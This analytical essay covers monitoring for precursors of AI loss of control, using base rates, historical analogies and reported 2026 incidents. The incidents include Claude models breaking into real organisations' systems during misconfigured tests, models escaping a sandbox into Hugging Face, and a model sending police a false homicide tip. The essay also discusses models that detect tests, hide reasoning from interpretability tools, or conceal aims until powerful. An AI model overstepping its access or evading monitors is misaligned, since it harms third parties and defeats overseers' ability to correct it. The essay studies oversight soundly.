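Of the 5,085 years with an alarm, only 90 contain a precursor, so an alarm is right about 1.8% of the time. Years without a precursor are so much more common that false alarms in 5% of them far outnumber the real alarms. People can easily mistake the indicator's 90% detection rate for the share of its alarms that are real.

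A second indicator of the same quality helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both alarms would sound in 81 of the 100 years with a precursor and in about 250 of the years without one, so about a quarter of double alarms would be correct. But people who waited for both alarms would miss 19% of precursors instead of 10%.

Two indicators that share a cause of error add much less information than two independent ones. For example, both might mistake a story a model wrote about escaping for a real plan. If the second indicator also went off in half of the first one's false alarms, only about 3% of double alarms would be real.

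### How strong a response one alarm can justify

An alarm that is right 1.8% of the time still matters, because a precursor is about 18 times as likely after the alarm as before it. Whether that is enough depends on how people respond to the alarm.

Suppose that every precursor leads to the $10 trillion catastrophe from the earlier break-even example unless somebody intervenes. After a single alarm, a $1 billion response that averts a tenth of the loss would save about $18 billion on average, well above its cost. The $100 billion restriction, which averts half of the loss, would save just under $90 billion, so it would not be worth imposing. After a double alarm from independent indicators, the restriction would save about $1.2 trillion. Even if only one precursor in ten led to catastrophe, the restriction would narrowly pay for itself after a double alarm.

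With these figures, one alarm justifies an investigation and two independent alarms justify a restriction. If the loss is instead the $1,000 trillion used earlier for extinction, the restriction would be worth its cost even without an alarm, so the indicator would not affect the decision to adopt it.

Anthropic has had to sort through many false alarms. In September 2026 the company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training its models, for cases where a model had broken into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and no others as serious.

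This was a reasonable way to search, because a false alarm only meant that an AI read another transcript. But Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models. If they share a blind spot, such as finding the same excuse convincing, the reviewer might miss the cases that matter most.

### What silence shows

A year without an alarm is reassuring only if the indicator would probably have detected a precursor. In the table, 10 of the 94,915 years without an alarm contain one, so seeing no alarm lowers the probability of a precursor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. If the indicator detected only 20% of precursors, seeing no alarm would lower the probability only to about 1 in 1,200.

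It is hard to know which of these situations applies. Anthropic's wider search detected all four known incidents, but a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still have a one-in-twenty chance of detecting all four. These four may also have been unusually easy to find, since they were already known.

Small searches can easily miss rare behaviour. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spanning six runs. If the company had checked a random 10,000 of those runs, it would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six.

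A low rate in one setting also does not guarantee a low rate in another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with deliberate internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is almost 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's own review. The models and tests differed, so the comparison does not show that one model is 5,000 times as dangerous as the other, but the rate in the review would have been a poor guide to the rate in the exercise.

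### When a warning comes late

The incidents of 2026 show that warning signs can go unnoticed in a company's records for a long time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then began reviewing its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases it had found by 30 July, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

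That review missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January. In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test and the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

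In a much less serious case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. It did so on 18 July while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The website that received the tip is itself a kind of monitoring system, and every invented tip makes it harder for detectives to find the real ones.

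Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described several kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. Some cases involved websites run by American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins.

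Legal deadlines for reporting would not have solved the main problem. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so they don't start while the evidence is unread. A duty to search the records regularly would address this more directly.

Reporting an incident can also lead others to search for similar ones. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first review, and preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to the fourth incident. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have found its own incidents much later or not at all. A company deciding whether to publish an embarrassing incident may consider only the harm to its reputation, although much of the benefit goes to people who learn what to look for.

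### When people explain the warning away

People can also see a warning sign in time and decide that it does not matter. Engineers first found heat damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets in 1981. More flights returned safely with damaged seals, and managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching *Challenger* in unusually cold weather. Their managers overruled them, a seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

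People found the earlier flights reassuring because they judged the damage only by its consequences, when they should also have asked what it showed about the seals. AI incidents can be misjudged in the same way. A false tip may do very little harm and still be evidence that a model will take consequential actions nobody asked for.

Anthropic had seen signs of the problem before its models broke into real systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed the break-ins on poor operational security and two tendencies in its models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. They were a good reason to check whether tests were connected to the internet before running such models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards,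 although knowing about them could not have revealed that a partner had connected a test by mistake. The earlier descriptions also don't show that anyone explained the tendencies away.

Treating every minor mistake as a precursor would produce the many false alarms described above. Agreeing on triggers in advance helps more, but people may still argue over whether an incident has met one, as they could with the think tank's ambiguous warning levels. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, and they cite climate negotiations as a precedent.

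### When the indicator stops working

An indicator can also stop tracking the danger while appearing to work normally. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on real journeys, and US regulators exposed the deception in 2015.

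Models that recognise tests create a similar problem, although nobody has to program them to cheat. Interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal workings, may not solve it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report evidence that AI systems can conceal their reasoning from these tools. Training can make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever a warning sign appears, the sign may disappear because the model no longer has the dangerous tendency or because it has learned to hide it, and the developer cannot tell which from the sign alone.

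Suppose that an indicator used to detect 90% of precursors but now detects only 20%, and nobody has noticed. After a silent year, people would put the probability of a precursor at 1 in 9,500 when it was really about 1 in 1,200, an eightfold underestimate. They would have trouble discovering the error from their records, because precursors are so rare that a long run of silent years is likely whether or not the indicator still works well.

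One remedy is to plant a precursor. Researchers can train a model to conceal something and see whether the monitoring team catches it without being warned. They need to repeat this with new models and new kinds of concealment, because a team that caught last year's planted model may not be able to catch this year's. The other remedy is to look at real use as well as tests, which is how Volkswagen was exposed.

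### When people prepare for the wrong scenario

People can foresee a general danger but misjudge the form it will take. The UK's pandemic planning, for example, put influenza first and did not allow for spread by people without symptoms.

That difference alone can make a plan fail. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and officials isolate everybody as soon as they show symptoms. If 10% of infections come from people without symptoms, each case leads to 0.3 more and the outbreak dies out. If 40% do, each case leads to 1.2 more and the outbreak keeps growing, even though officials have carried out the plan perfectly. These figures are illustrative, but they show why Mengesha and colleagues say that preparing for the wrong kind of pandemic made the response ineffective.

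Monitoring could fail by watching for AI systems that rebel and missing the danger from systems that comply. A government might carefully test whether its AI systems resist shutdown, and find that none do, while its departments become too dependent on them to switch them off. Monitoring could also miss a model that hides its aims until it has enough power, because the model would show no warning signs while there was still time to stop it.

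An official review of the UK's preparations recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how they affect one another. However, officials who plan for too many scenarios may not prepare well for any of them. Planning by capabilities, as Mengesha and colleagues propose, partly avoids this problem. In 2026 the UK assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the results. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, although a red team can also fail to think of a scenario.

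### What if the danger comes too fast?

Some failures leave no time to act once they begin. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. By the time the losses made the problem obvious, it was too late for the firm to stay independent, and another company bought it.

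Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, argues that AI may pose the same problem on a far larger scale. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and now holds that post at Resolution, a research organisation. He estimates a roughly 50% chance of extinction, though he doesn't claim this is precise, and thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. His main point is that several fundamental disagreements about AI will probably remain unresolved "until it's too late to change course", so he wants to pause AI development now.

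In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving explained why the evidence may come so late. While models are less capable than people, people can usually judge the models' work and correct its mistakes. Once models are more capable than people, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Irving expects an abrupt change at that point, and all the existing evidence comes from before it. A developer can try again after an experiment that produces a weak model, but a serious enough failure of alignment may be irreversible.

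The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) argues that AI with the general abilities of a human is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. It cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. The precedent is striking, but a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won, while a system trying to master biology or politics would often have to wait for the results of its actions.

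Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, by contrast, think loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over society, the economy and decision-making, and that early detection would give people time to intervene. All seven of their indicators have already appeared in experiments or real use, while people still have control. This is consistent with a danger that builds up slowly, but also with a slow build-up followed by a sudden change.

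Their own historical examples are consistent with the second possibility. They mention accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices in which an extensively tested system went beyond its operators' ability to intervene in real time. The weaknesses behind such an accident may develop over years, even though the accident itself can take minutes. Knight Capital's emails likewise arrived before the losses began. Whether monitoring can help therefore depends on whether people could detect and correct the earlier weaknesses, not just on whether the final event would be sudden.

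### What speed implies for monitoring

Monitoring is less likely to give a warning in time if the onset is sudden. In the earlier example, it gave a timely warning 30% of the time and was worth its cost if the yearly risk of catastrophe was above about 0.07%. If a sudden onset reduced the chance of a timely warning to 5%, that threshold would rise to about 0.44%. If a gradual onset raised the chance to 60%, the threshold would fall to about 0.04%. The dispute over how sudden the onset would be therefore changes the threshold by a factor of 12, which is less than many disagreements about the probability of catastrophe itself.

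The speed of AI progress also affects where to set a trigger. Suppose a government needs a year to pass and enforce a law, and the length of task that models can complete keeps growing tenfold each year. The trigger must be set at one-tenth of the level where the danger begins, or the law will take effect too late. An early trigger will cause more false alarms, so the first response should be inexpensive or easy to reverse. Governments can also shorten the delay by passing the law in advance, to take effect when the trigger is reached.

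Monitoring would have a better chance of working if the loss were gradual, but it could still fail. The loss may never look dramatic enough on any one day to justify stopping, and each new dependence on AI makes stopping harder. People might therefore be reluctant to act on early warnings, even though there would be many of them. If the loss were sudden, they might be willing to act but not have enough time.

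Even if Irving's 50% were spread evenly over 30 years, it would amount to about 2.3% a year, which is above the 2% that justified the $100 billion restriction in the earlier example. On that estimate, waiting for more evidence could be a serious mistake, though Irving's argument is not mainly about how much to spend on monitoring. But a sceptic does not have to accept 50% just because the debates are unresolved. The tournament's superforecasters faced many of the same uncertainties and estimated a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI by 2100. Besides showing that the uncertainties exist, Irving needs to give reasons for expecting them to turn out badly.

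A pause would still require monitoring. Somebody would have to check whether companies and countries were complying, and whether researchers had learned enough to end the pause safely.

### Watching instead of acting

Monitoring can become an excuse for delay, because commissioning another study is easier than telling an industry to stop. In 1898 a British factory inspector reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. A government study in 1930 found lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it examined. Britain introduced dust controls the following year, but despite the evidence that asbestos was dangerous, it did not ban the last type until 1999.

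Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, fears something similar with AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Anyone who expects a warning to produce action should be able to name a warning that would be enough. Miotti's criticism is justified if every incident leads only to promises of closer monitoring.

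The incidents of 2026 led the UK AI Security Institute to stop enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic, which also changed its own security practices. These were sensible responses to failures in testing, but like the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, they were much less disruptive than halting development.

A monitoring programme can guard against endless delay by setting a deadline for a decision as well as a trigger. Officials would state beforehand what they will do if the evidence is still ambiguous by then, which is quite likely with AI. They might require extra safeguards until a developer resolves the doubt, or let the developer proceed but review the decision six months later. The choice will be contentious, since it determines who bears the burden of continued ignorance. But if officials leave it open, development will continue by default.
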